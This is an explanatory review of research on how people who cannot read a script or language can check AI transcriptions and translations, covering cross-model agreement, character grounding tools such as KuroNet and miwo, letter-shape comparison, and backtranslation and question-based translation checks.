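Choosing a second model from another company may help less than one would expect. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' internal judgements of claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. That share depends on the models' accuracy as well as their similarity, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. An accurate second model from the same company may therefore be a better choice than an inaccurate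 one from another company.

Adding more models brings less and less new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With the measured correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6. By this formula, a second model adds 0.44 of a vote and a ninth adds only 0.04. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict.

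If every model gets a share β of the questions wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that β was near zero for a set of multiple-choice science questions but clearly above zero when models had to answer the same questions freely. Transcription is more like answering freely, because the model isn't given a short list of possible words. In Humphries's test, even a perfect judge choosing among the three readings would have left the 33 errors they shared.

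*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that wrong answers GPT models gave consistently also appeared in Claude models, more often than chance would explain for two of the three tested. These studies of shared errors used questions and short texts, not page images, so their figures may not apply to transcription.

### Scoring whole pages

Comparison can also help a user sort pages by quality. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Consensus Entropy* that correct transcriptions of a page resemble one another, while wrong ones tend to differ. Their program collects readings from several models and scores their disagreement, based on the number of character edits between each pair. It combines the readings if the score is low and sends the page to a stronger model if it is high.

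The researchers compared this method with showing a model the page image and a transcription and asking it for a quality score. They used transcriptions of 1,000 pages that a person had graded. In the first method, GPT-4o made its own transcription of each page, and the program measured how much it differed from the one being tested. The table gives each method's F1 score for each quality level. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the pages at that level and includes few others.

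| Quality of the transcription | GPT-4o as judge | Comparison with GPT-4o's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near perfect | 72.12 | 57.29 |
| Minor errors | 18.42 | 40.19 |
| Partly correct | 21.47 | 38.67 |
| Mostly wrong | 48.21 | 65.44 |
| Overall | 40.0 | 48.0 |

Comparison was better at finding bad pages, while judging was better at recognizing near-perfect ones. With two Qwen models in place of GPT-4o, comparison scored 51.3 and 51.0 overall, and judging scored 36.1 and 39.8. These scores are too low to rely on for a single page, but a user with hundreds of transcriptions could use comparison to decide which to discard or redo first.

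*OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025) describes the 1,000 pages and reports the same scores for GPT-4o, so it is not independent confirmation. Most of the pages came from sources such as academic papers, textbooks and e-books in Chinese or English, and about half of the transcriptions were near perfect. A collector's old leaf in an unfamiliar script is much harder to transcribe.

Comparison may also show which model to prefer. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four chat apps on eye charts in which a capital E points up, down, left or right. In the default mode, GPT got 97.0% of the directions right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. The researchers then measured how often each model matched the most common answer across all models, modes and operators, which does not require knowing the right answers. GPT matched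 it 97.2% of the time and Gemini 44.2%, and the correlation between these rates and accuracy was 0.998.

This correlation is much better evidence for ranking models than for trusting any one answer. All four models agreed on only 31.8% of the symbols in the default mode. Each model's own answers also counted towards the most common answer, which slightly inflates the correlation.

A shared bias could make the method fail completely. The models tended to read an E as pointing right, its usual direction. On a chart where every E does point right, this bias makes the models both agree and answer correctly, so agreement looks more reliable than it is. If they shared a bias towards a wrong answer, the method would give the best score to the models that gave that answer most often.

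### Adding a traditional recogniser

A traditional recogniser has little or no language prior, so it should make different errors from a VLM. The recogniser in *PP-OCRv6* (2026) kept deliberate misspellings and repeated characters that several VLMs corrected, though the evidence is examples from its developers. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that only VLMs produced stray computer markup or Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Gardella and colleagues also suspect that the two kinds of software fail in different places, but say this needs more testing.

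If a VLM turns "Mooss" into "Moose", comparing its reading with that of a recogniser that copies the letters will probably reveal the change. The comparison is less likely to help with a faint or broken stroke, which both kinds of software could misread.

The main drawback is false alarms. Humphries reports that the best specialised programs misread about 20% of words in old handwriting unless someone first trains them on similar pages. On 10,060 words, such a program would produce roughly 2,000 flags instead of 374, most of them caused by its own mistakes. The pairing is more practical for print. On Ancient Greek editions, for example, the recogniser Kraken had a median character error rate of 4.1%, the same as one of the VLMs. For difficult handwriting, a user could limit the comparison to names and numbers.

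### When only one model can read the script

A majority vote among models can fail when only one of them can read the script. Models tend to replace an unfamiliar script with a more common one, and Kargaran and colleagues found that the most frequent substitutes were Latin, Arabic and Devanagari. If one model reads the collector's leaf correctly and two others write Devanagari, the vote will choose the wrong script. Few models return a blank instead. One small model, dots.ocr, did so for 42.1% of outputs on average, but another, LightOn-OCR-2, did so for only 0.9%.

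The collector can learn more by checking whether the texts themselves match. Two models that invent text are unlikely to invent the same long passage, so close agreement in an uncommon script suggests that both can read it. A famous prayer or scripture could be an exception, because both models might reproduce it from memory. If no two readings match, one model may still be right, but the collector cannot tell which from the comparison.

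This problem also affects languages with familiar alphabets. A commenter on Humphries's article had found that no other model could match Gemini on Polish handwriting, so planned to compare two Gemini models. Two models from the same company may share more errors than models from different companies, but a model that reads Polish badly would add many false alarms.

### How people respond to conflicting answers

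Even when a comparison gives useful information, people may not use it well. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw advice from one, three or five simulated AIs, each right 70% of the time. Small panels led to more accurate decisions than a single AI, but larger ones did not improve accuracy further. Strong agreement among the AIs made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and a single dissenting AI reduced this effect. When the AIs were widely split, people became confused and relied on the advice less appropriately.

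People may also respond more to agreement than to disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gave advice about prices based partly on an image and partly on a list of attributes. People followed the advice more often when they were shown that the two assessments agreed. Showing them a disagreement did not change their decisions, even though the disagreements contained useful information about when the AI was wrong. This may be because nobody explained what a disagreement meant.

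Disagreement can also make people too suspicious. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that when second opinions disagreed with an AI more often, people accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations but rejected more of its correct ones. In the small ChatGPT study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, some participants lost confidence when they saw the chatbot change its answer.

The participants in these experiments could weigh the advice against their own judgement. The collector has no opinion about the text on her leaf, so three matching readings may persuade her even more. It would help her to decide, before she sees the readings, what to do if they differ and which words to have an expert check even if they all agree.

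## Matching each character to the marks on the page

Although the collector cannot read her leaf, she can check whether marks with the same reading look alike, as long as she knows which mark each letter of the transcription stands for. She can do this even when every model has given her the same text. Researchers call a link from each part of an AI reading to its place in the source "grounding", and software usually shows it as a box or highlight on the image. How much she can learn from a box depends on whether the software found the mark first or wrote the text first.

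### Finding a mark, then naming it

Japanese writers and printers used a cursive style called kuzushiji for over a thousand years. Schools dropped it after a reform in 1900, so most Japanese people cannot read a book printed 150 years ago. Clanuwat, Lamb and Kitamoto (2019), in *KuroNet*, describe a traditional recogniser that locates each character on such a page and then names it:

1. It rescales the image to 640 by 640 points.
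2. At each point, it estimates the probability that there is a character rather than background.
3. Where it finds a character, it estimates the probability of each of about 4,000 possible ones.
4. It groups neighbouring points so that each mark gets a single reading.

The probability of a particular character *k* at a point is therefore

P(k) = P(there is a character) × P(k, given that there is a character)

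Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.99 that a character is written at a certain spot, 0.55 that it is one particular character, and 0.40 that it is another that looks similar. The user sees only the more probable reading, in the right place, even though it could easily be wrong. KuroNet makes errors of this kind, sometimes choosing a kanji (a character of Chinese origin) that shares visible parts with the correct one.

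It can also mistake a stain for a character. The naming step then gives the stain a reading, even though it was never trained on blank paper. On books that KuroNet had not trained on, 82% of the characters it gave were correct, and it correctly read 77% of those on the page. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.79. Ueki and Kojima (2020) report in *Survey on Deep Learning-based Kuzushiji Recognition* that the winners of a 2019 contest reached 0.95, mostly with programs that also locate characters before naming them. The contest pages were somewhat easier.

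### Writing the text, then finding it

A vision-language model can write a whole transcription without linking any word to a place on the page. Other software can add boxes later by looking for each word on the page. If a model reads the pilgrim's "ccc" as "cc", that software will probably still find the right spot, because the words on either side match, and draw a box labeled "cc" around all three letters.

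Such a box shows where the word belongs, but not why the model chose it. The model may have relied on its expectations about which words are likely and hardly used the marks. KuroNet instead bases each reading on the image at that point, so a wrong reading is usually a misreading of those particular marks.

Even so, KuroNet's designers made it use the surrounding characters as well as the marks inside the box, because a simple line in kuzushiji can stand for several characters depending on what comes before it. The character 見 can be a kanji or a sign for a sound. Human transcribers decide from context, but Clanuwat and Kitamoto (2021) explain in *“miwo” AI Kuzushiji Recognition Application for Document Examination* that their software tends to choose whichever label is more common in its training data. They suggest adding a language model to solve this, but that could again lead to unusual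 text being replaced with likely text.

Some newer models output the text and position of each line together. Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *GutenOCR*, trained two Qwen models to give each line's text with four numbers for the edges of its box. The models predict these numbers in the same way as the words, so nothing guarantees that the words came from inside the box.

The boxes can also be wrong. On a varied set of English documents, the original Qwen models' boxes matched only about 2% of the marked lines of text. After training, the smaller model's boxes matched 62% and the larger model's matched 55%. The original models are small and no longer current, but anyone who asks a chatbot to draw boxes should first check that the boxes are on the writing.

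### Tools for reading cursive Japanese

The phone app miwo, released in 2021, recognizes individual kuzushiji characters. The Center for Open Data in the Humanities (2022) presents it as a way for people who cannot read kuzushiji to use old documents. The user photographs a page, and the app shows the modern form of each character over the photo. Users can display a box around each character, correct a reading and save the result. According to Akihabara News, selecting a character also brings up similar-looking ones and examples of the character in classical texts.

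The examples are probably the most useful feature for someone who cannot read the page, because users can compare its marks with ones that experts have already read. The correction feature helps people who know more. In The Digital Orientalist's *Practicing Reading Cursive Japanese with Miwo* (2022), a trained reader explains that even a wrong suggestion can help by pointing to a component of the right character, which the reader can then confirm from context. Clanuwat and Kitamoto added the correction feature partly because earlier versions looked fully automatic, and they wanted users to see that the AI makes mistakes.

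Because the software finds characters separately, it must then put them in order. The developers tried a neural network for this, but it sometimes made unexpected errors that were hard to find. They chose fixed rules instead, because people can understand their errors more easily. If a passage makes no sense, the software may have read the characters correctly but put them in the wrong order. In some old personal letters, the order depends on the thickness of the brushstrokes as well as on position.

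The response to the miwo app shows how easily people overrate a reading they cannot check. Most comments on social media praised the app, while some complained that it could not read kuzushiji script at all. Clanuwat and Kitamoto argue that the reactions differed because almost nobody in Japan can read the script, so even a flawed reading impresses most users, while experts notice the mistakes. The software was also trained mainly on books printed from carved woodblocks, and it is less accurate on the handwritten documents and scrolls that many users photograph.

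Other Japanese tools offer different ways to compare the reading with the image:

- In a web viewer for museum and library images, the user can select a region and have KuroNet read all its characters, or have a second program read just one, as *KuroNet Kuzushiji Recognition and Its Impact on Historical Big Data Research* describes. A difference between the two readings would mark a character worth checking.
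- Fuminoha Viewer can lay the transcription over the original image, according to The Digital Orientalist's *Komonjo Camera, the AI App for Reading Cursive Japanese Characters* (2024).
- The transcription platform in Minna de Honkoku's *みんなで翻刻OCRについて* finds the lines and their order before reading them. The user can correct the layout at that stage, which someone can often do without recognizing a single character.

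Ueki and Kojima also describe a system that prints 〓 in place of characters it cannot identify reliably and leaves them for an expert. A lay user can see this symbol at once, whereas a guess would look like any other character.

### Tools that show lines, words or passages

GutenOCR can transcribe a page with a box for each line, read only a box the user chooses, or show every line that contains a given phrase. Heidenreich and colleagues argue that boxes make errors easier to spot. Invented text may have a box over blank paper, and missing text leaves writing with no box. The collector could notice both without knowing the script. But if the model replaces a real sentence with an invented one, the box may cover real writing and look normal.

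Having the model reread a chosen box is also a weaker test than cropping the image, because GutenOCR still receives the whole page and the surrounding text can influence its reading. On business and scientific documents like those in its training, it had a character error rate of 11% to 13% on this task, compared with 53% to 70% for the original models. Its developers did not train it for old manuscripts or unfamiliar scripts.

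ArchivePearl, the web tool described in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, shows the page and the transcription side by side. Where models disagree, Gemini 3.5 Flash highlights the doubtful word in the text and the matching place in the image. The reviewer compares the two and makes any correction. This helps lay users mainly with differences they can settle without being able to read the text, such as "cc" versus "ccc".

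InkSight, a tool for Arabic manuscripts, links its answers to passages of a transcription rather than to marks on the page. It cuts each page into lines and has a vision-language model transcribe them one at a time (Sakhovskiy, Ulitin and colleagues, *InkSight*, 2026). The user can then ask, for example, whether a book mentions trade routes, and gets an answer with the passages the software retrieved as evidence.

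Those passages show that the answer is based on the transcription, but the transcription may be wrong. InkSight's model had a character error rate of 24% and a word error rate of 60% on manuscripts from the 12th to 19th centuries. A misread place name could become evidence for a trade route that the book never mentions. If the software finds nothing relevant, it is instructed to make that clear and give general historical background. A lay user should not mistake that background for something in the manuscript.

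### Checking a leaf without knowing a letter

The collector can do a similar check with an image viewer and a word processor. Suppose a model identifies her leaf as Hebrew and transcribes it. She should first compare several marks with a table of the Hebrew alphabet, in case the model has substituted a more common script for the real one. Some scripts are easy to tell apart. Devanagari letters, for example, usually hang from a horizontal line, which Gujarati letters lack. If few of the marks on her leaf resemble any Hebrew letter, there is no point in checking individual words.

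Next she counts. She asks the model to start a new line wherever the page does, then counts the lines and the words in each. Hebrew has spaces between words, so she can do this without reading any of them. The first six lines of the leaf might have 7, 8, 6, 9, 7 and 8 words, while the transcription begins with lines of 7, 8, 9, 8 and 8. The two sets of numbers match best if the third line is missing:

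| Line on the leaf | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the leaf | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Words in the transcription | 7 | 8 | missing | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The fifth line also has one word too many. The model may have added a word or split one in two, so she compares word lengths in that line to find where the reading stops matching the page. This check could have revealed the missing line that recorded a prisoner's death in Havana. It cannot reveal a wrong word, or an omission and an addition that cancel out within a line.

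A difference doesn't always mean an error. The model may have joined two lines or left out a page number. KuroNet is designed to ignore the small pronunciation guides between columns of Japanese text, so a count that included them would suggest many omissions.

Once the lines match, she can compare the shapes. The Hebrew letters dalet (ד) and resh (ר) differ mainly at the top right, where dalet has a sharp corner and resh a rounded one. The difference can change a word, since אחד means "one" and אחר means "other". She can test the dalets as follows:

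1. She copies a dalet from the transcription and searches the text for it. Suppose there are 24.
2. She finds each one on the leaf by counting lines, then words and letters from the right, since Hebrew runs from right to left.
3. She crops the 24 marks from the image and puts them side by side. In 23 of them the corner is sharp, but in one it is rounded.
4. She gathers the marks that the model read as resh. The odd one looks more like these.
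5. She compares both groups with letters in dated manuscripts from about the same period and region as her leaf.

She now has good reason to doubt one letter, and she has a possible correction for it. But the scribe may have written one dalet carelessly, so she should record both readings and ask an expert before changing the text.

The last step matters because the first four depend on the model being right most of the time. If the model read every resh as a dalet, she would find a mixed group with no obvious odd one out. If it consistently swapped the two letters, both groups would look uniform. Dated specimens could reveal either problem.

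For Japanese, Ueki and Kojima describe a University of Tokyo database with 280,000 images of about 6,000 characters, from the 8th to the 18th century. Users of such collections should choose examples that fit the whole page, because someone who searches every century for a match to one doubtful mark will probably find one by chance.

Comparing the shapes of characters can reveal some errors that comparing different models' readings cannot. Every model may write "Moose" for "Mooss", but the last mark will still look like the other s's on the page and unlike the e's. When a model substitutes a likelier letter, the error may be easier to see than a traditional recogniser's mistake, because the likelier letter need not resemble the written one. This check takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with names, numbers and words on which models disagree.

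### Volunteers who matched Greek letters

Ancient Lives, an online project that ran from 2011 to 2018, asked the public to do something similar. Volunteers clicked on a mark in an image of a damaged Greek papyrus from the Egyptian city of Oxyrhynchus, then chose a letter from an on-screen keyboard. When they pointed to a key, they saw two handwritten examples of that letter.

In *Exploring Learning Approaches for Ancient Greek Character Recognition with Citizen Science Data*, Swindall, Croisdale and colleagues (2021) turned volunteers' readings into 399,330 labelled images. They kept a mark only if at least three volunteers agreed on it, and labelled it with the most common answer. Their best recogniser, trained on these images, matched the volunteers' answer about 93% of the time. The volunteers therefore labelled similar shapes fairly consistently, but the figure does not measure how often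 they were right.

It is also unclear how much Greek the volunteers knew. According to the University of Minnesota's *Research project combines astrophysics and archeology to decipher ancient texts*, they needed none, but The Independent's *Ancient Egypt* describes people with at least a rudimentary knowledge of the alphabet. Many Greek letters resemble Latin ones, so the collector would probably find a completely unfamiliar script harder.

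### Where comparing shapes fails

In a joined script, a lay user may not know where one letter ends and the next begins. Clanuwat and colleagues write that software has this problem too, because separating the letters and recognizing them depend on each other. A user could compare whole words instead. If the transcription contains the same word five times, the five groups of marks should look broadly alike.

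When a scribe abbreviates a word, its marks and letters no longer match one to one. In medieval Latin manuscripts, a stroke above a vowel often stands for an m or n that the scribe left out. A model may write the missing letter, which someone counting marks would see as an addition. Asking the model to put such letters in brackets would help, provided it does so consistently.

One letter can also have several unrelated shapes. Old Japanese books, for example, write あ with forms that developed from different kanji, including 安 and 阿. Someone who compares every mark read as あ might reject correct readings because the shapes don't match. The miwo app can show the kanji each form came from, so users can group the marks by kanji before comparing them.

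The Ancient Lives data may contain a similar problem. It includes 46,334 images of omicron but only 62 of sigma, one of the most common letters in Greek. Scribes of papyri usually wrote sigma like a C, so the volunteers or the researchers may have treated that form as a separate symbol.

Most Arabic letters change shape depending on whether they stand alone or come at the beginning, middle or end of a joined group. A digital transcription normally uses the same character for all of these forms, so a search for one letter will bring up marks that look quite different. The user should sort these marks by position before comparing them. Each position will then have fewer examples, and an uncommon letter may have no second example to compare.

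### Marks that could be either of two letters

Some marks are ambiguous even to people who know the script. In *Shape vs. Context*, Haraguchi (2026) studied the Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. For each of ten fonts, a program generated 15 images that gradually turned one character into the other. Thirty people and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, identified the characters one at a time.

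As the images came to look more like "n", people chose "n" more often, until nearly all of them did. Gemini followed the same trend but chose "n" less often than people did at the end. GPT moved back towards "so" at the last image, which was the clearest "n". Cropping the image to a single character removes misleading context, but it doesn't ensure that a model will read the character as a person would.

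Haraguchi then took an image that people had read as *n* about half the time and used it as a character in words, such as the last character of ワイン ("wine"). Some words also contained a clear *so* or *n* elsewhere. About 390 people chose the word they thought they saw, and each model answered ten times.

| Where the ambiguous mark appeared | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
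| Alone | n about half the time | Never n | n about 40% of the time |
| In a word that normally has so | Mostly so | Slightly more n than so | Mostly so |
| In a word that normally has n | Mostly n | Mostly n | Almost always n |
| In a word that normally has so, with another clear so or n | Mostly so | Mostly so | Mostly so |
| In a word that normally has n, with another clear so or n | Mostly n | Mostly n | Almost always n |

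GPT never read the ambiguous mark as n when it stood alone, but usually read it as n in words that normally have n. A box around the mark would look the same in both cases. People also relied on context, so a model is not necessarily wrong to do so. Someone who knows no Japanese would find that the mark falls between clear examples of the two characters. The shape alone cannot settle the reading, so the user needs someone who knows the word.

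The study does not show how well a user who cannot read the characters would do. Haraguchi recruited participants through a Japanese website and gave them instructions in Japanese, so they could presumably read both characters.

### What a test with lay users would measure

None of the studies described here tests whether boxes and highlights help people who cannot read the script. Heidenreich and colleagues give plausible reasons why boxes should help reviewers, but people may use them differently when they cannot read what is inside.

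Researchers could give lay users pages that experts have already transcribed, along with AI readings that contain known errors. One group would see only the page and the AI reading. A second group would also see boxes around words or single characters, and a third would see the boxes and a set of dated specimens. The researchers would record how many wrong readings each group accepted, how many correct ones it rejected and how long the work took.

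Studies of these boxes would need to report results separately for omissions, inventions, look-alike letters and corrected spellings, since boxes probably help more with some of these than with others. They should also include unusual but correct letter forms, to see how often people reject them. Some boxes should fit a word exactly but come with a wrong reading, because people may trust a reading more when its box is accurate, and in that case grounding could make overreliance worse.

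## Checking a translation without knowing the language

Even when a transcription is accurate, a user who doesn't know its language needs a translation. Comparing the letters in the transcription with those on the page cannot show whether the translation is right. The checks a user can make depend on whether they understand the transcription or the translation.

A sender writes in a language they know and has software translate the message for someone else. For example, an American doctor might give a patient discharge instructions machine-translated into Chinese. She knows what her original means but cannot read the translation. A reader of a foreign document has the opposite problem. The collector can read an English translation of her leaf, but not the leaf itself.

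Most experiments on checking translations have studied people sending messages. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, point out that the sender is responsible for making sure the recipient understands the message correctly. People who ask AI what a text means are readers, so results for senders don't always apply to them.

### One mistranslated sentence and four checks

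Deng and colleagues cite a hospital instruction that Google Translate reversed. It began "hold the kidney medicine", which in American medical English means to stop taking it for now, but the Chinese translation told patients to keep taking it. A doctor who knows no Chinese could check the translation in four ways.

In backtranslation, software translates the Chinese back into English, and the doctor compares the result with what she wrote.

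Question-and-answer comparison also uses a backtranslation, but it directs her to particular differences. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a program that works as follows:

1. A model lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and another program removes any that the sentence does not support.
2. A model uses the remaining facts to write questions that the original answers.
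3. The model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.
4. The program compares the two answers. If they differ, the translation may be wrong.

Quality estimation software scores a translation without comparing it to a correct one. Developers usually train it on people's ratings of earlier translations. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) used a program that gives scores from −1 to 1 and converted them into three labels: the translation is consistent with the original, keeps most of its meaning, or keeps only some of it.

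Error highlighting uses similar software to mark words in the translation that are probably wrong, often using different colours for minor and serious errors.

The table shows what the doctor might see if each check detected the error.

| Check | What the doctor sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor" | The instruction is reversed, if she reads closely |
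| Question-and-answer comparison | "What should the patient do with the medicine?" Original: hold it. Backtranslation: keep taking it | The instruction is reversed |
| Quality estimation | A label such as "keeps only some of the meaning" | Something is wrong, but not what |
| Error highlighting | Some Chinese characters in red | Something is wrong with words she can't read |

### When a second error hides the first

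Backtranslation involves two translations, and *SemMT* (2020) notes that a difference between the original and the backtranslated text does not show which translation went wrong. If the Chinese is correct but the English that comes back is wrong, the doctor might reject a good translation.

An error in translating back can also hide an error in the first translation. Suppose the software wrongly takes "hold" to mean "keep" and chooses a Chinese verb with that meaning. If it then translates the verb back as "hold", the doctor will see her own sentence again. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites an early example in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly. A program could do this by translating "tit" as the name of the bird and then translating that name back as "tit".

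Ki and colleagues measured how often such errors disappear in backtranslation. They had GPT-4o plant serious errors in human translations of English texts about COVID-19, then used Google Translate to translate the results back into English. On average across five languages, 87.8% of added facts, 86.6% of omissions and 90.2% of altered words were still identifiable in the backtranslation. Even a sender who compared the two English texts perfectly would therefore have missed 10% to 13% of the errors. These figures are approximate because a model also judged whether each error was identifiable.

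A return translation may hide errors more often when the same system translates in both directions, because it can confuse the same two meanings each time. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024), a study of Italian and the Alpine language Ladin, found that texts came back less like the originals when a different model made the return translation. A close match when one model does both translations may therefore reflect that model's tendencies as well as a good translation. It is safer to use another company's model for the return translation, in a new conversation.

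Even a good system's backtranslations are a poor guide to how well it translated a particular sentence. According to research reviewed in *INVAR-Agri*, scores that compare a text's meaning with that of its backtranslation reflect a translation system's overall quality, but are only weakly related to people's ratings of single sentences.

Question-and-answer comparison has the same problems, and it is also likely to miss details that appear only in the translation, because the questions come from the original. In one set of tests, the answers had an average similarity of 0.475 out of 1 when the translation altered a word's meaning and 0.746 when it left something out. The average was 0.809 when the translation added a false detail, almost the same as the 0.814 for harmless additions. If the Chinese translation included an instruction to stop a second medicine that the doctor never mentioned,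 this check might well miss it.

### An experiment with 73 English speakers

The same team then tested whether such checks help people. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish imagined passing COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. They then decided again after seeing one of four aids: a table of questions and answers, a backtranslation, error highlights, or a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality.

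Fifteen of the 20 translations contained planted errors, but some were harmless, such as a synonym or a changed word order. Five bilingual people had judged all the translations beforehand, and the researchers chose ten that were safe to share and ten that were not, so someone who guessed would be right half the time.

| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Bad translations accepted after | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
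|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 31.3% | 7.8% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 37.8% | 7.2% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 31.9% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 45.4% | 10.0% |

People with question tables made the most correct decisions, but they had also done best before they saw the tables. Backtranslation improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and question tables by 10.6. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The improvement with highlights was too small to rule out chance. One participant called them useless because they did not show what the marked Spanish words meant.

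Ki and colleagues define overreliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. By that measure, overreliance was highest with explanations. But in 31 of the 48 cases, the explanation led someone to hold back a good translation, which wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't misinform anyone. If overreliance instead means accepting a wrong translation, it was highest with highlights. People with explanations accepted about as few bad translations as people with question tables, but they rejected more good ones.

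People accepted nearly a third of the bad translations even with the best aid, compared with about half without one. The conditions were also favourable, because six of the ten bad translations had an altered word or a reversed statement, the kind of error that question-and-answer comparison detects best.

Real errors are harder to detect. When Ki and colleagues ran *AskQE* on medical translations with naturally occurring errors, the average similarity of the answers fell only from 0.736 for translations with negligible errors to 0.688 for those with critical ones. In a simulation, accepting or rejecting translations by this score gave the same decision as professional translators' ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score that compares the original with its backtranslation and 63.77% for a standard quality-estimation program.

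### Why earlier studies reached different conclusions

Backtranslation did less well in two earlier experiments. Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. The doctors first decided without help, then 35 saw Google's backtranslations and 30 saw quality-estimation labels.

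The researchers' main score rewarded confident right decisions and penalized confident wrong ones. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet backtranslation was much better at exposing translations that could harm patients. For an instruction about two antibiotics, 94% of the doctors who saw a backtranslation rightly withheld the Chinese translation, compared with 53% of those who saw a quality estimation label. The quality estimation software had labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the original.

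Quality estimation did better because it helped doctors accept good translations. Google translated the text into Chinese and back, and clumsy English in the back-translation could have made a good Chinese sentence look wrong. In the Spanish experiment, Google back-translated human translations with planted errors, so the English probably had fewer other problems. Spanish is also generally easier than Chinese for software to translate to and from English.

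Zouhar and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write requests for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and let them reword each one until they were satisfied with the Czech or Estonian translation. Native speakers then rated the translations. With backtranslation as the only aid, the writers' confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.61 without any aid. Translation quality averaged 4.24 with backtranslation and 4.17 without any aid, which is not a significant difference. Highlighting doubtful words lowered confidence to 2.84 and did not improve quality either.

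Most of the translations were already good, which left little room for improvement. The study also did not ask people to reject bad translations, the task in which backtranslation helped the doctors. But confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14), so a sender's feeling of reassurance after reading a backtranslation is not good evidence that the translation is right.

Senders can also fix an error by changing the original. Software translated "English" in "I teach my son English" as the Czech word for an Englishman, and the writer fixed this by changing it to "English language". But rewording can make a translation worse. When another writer changed an ID that "has expired" to one that is "out of date", the Czech came out closer to "obsolete".

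If the recipient is present, the sender can check what the recipient understood. Some clinicians interviewed by Deng and colleagues asked patients to repeat the treatment plan in their own words. If a patient answers that he will keep taking his kidney medicine, this reveals the error, provided his answer is translated correctly.

### When the reader knows only the translation

Suppose the hospital gives the patient its instructions in English, and he photographs them to get a Chinese translation. The Chinese tells him to keep taking the medicine, but he can't read the English to check whether that is right. Backtranslation would only give him a second English text that he can't read. Ki and colleagues say that backtranslation would not suit people who know only the language of the translation.

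Error highlights might suit readers of a translation better than they suited the English speakers, who could not use them because the marked words were in Spanish. A reader would see the marks on words he understands. If the software marked the Chinese for "keep taking", he would know what to ask the hospital about. Explanations would also work if the model wrote them in his language. None of these studies tested either aid with readers.

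Without such help, readers tend to judge a translation by its fluency, as Xiao and colleagues note, though they can learn very little from it. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine had translated an excerpt, and were right in only 34 of 60 cases. When they compared two versions, they nearly always thought the one they preferred was the human translation.

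### Comparing independent translations

A reader can ask several models to translate a text into his own language and compare the results. If one Chinese translation says to keep taking a medicine and another says to stop, a patient can see the conflict without knowing English. As with transcriptions, agreement between the translations is weaker evidence that they are right if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

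Comparing translations is difficult because two good ones rarely use the same words. One translator of a Buddhist text may write "suffering" where another writes "stress", and both may be defensible. It helps to ignore style and compare names, numbers, negatives, and who does what to whom. The reader could also use each translation to answer the same questions and compare the answers, a version of question-and-answer comparison that requires no backtranslation.

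*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) offers the best evidence on checks a reader could use. Three AI models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture into English from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of three stronger models judged 3,000 of the translations using a published human translation, and found major errors in 207. A major error might reverse a statement, leave out something essential or attribute an action to the wrong person.

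Metzger then tested checks that do not use the human translation. Each check ranked the 3,000 translations by risk. The table shows how many of the 207 major errors each check placed in its riskiest fifth. A random fifth would contain about 41.

| Check | Major errors found |
|---|---|
| Translating back into Pali and comparing the text with the original | 139 (67.1%) |
| Rare wording in the original, combined with disagreement among the translations | 147 (71.0%) |
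| Both of these checks together | 150 (72.5%) |
| Scores from models similar to the translators | 164 (79.2%) |
| Scores from stronger models | 196 (94.7%) |

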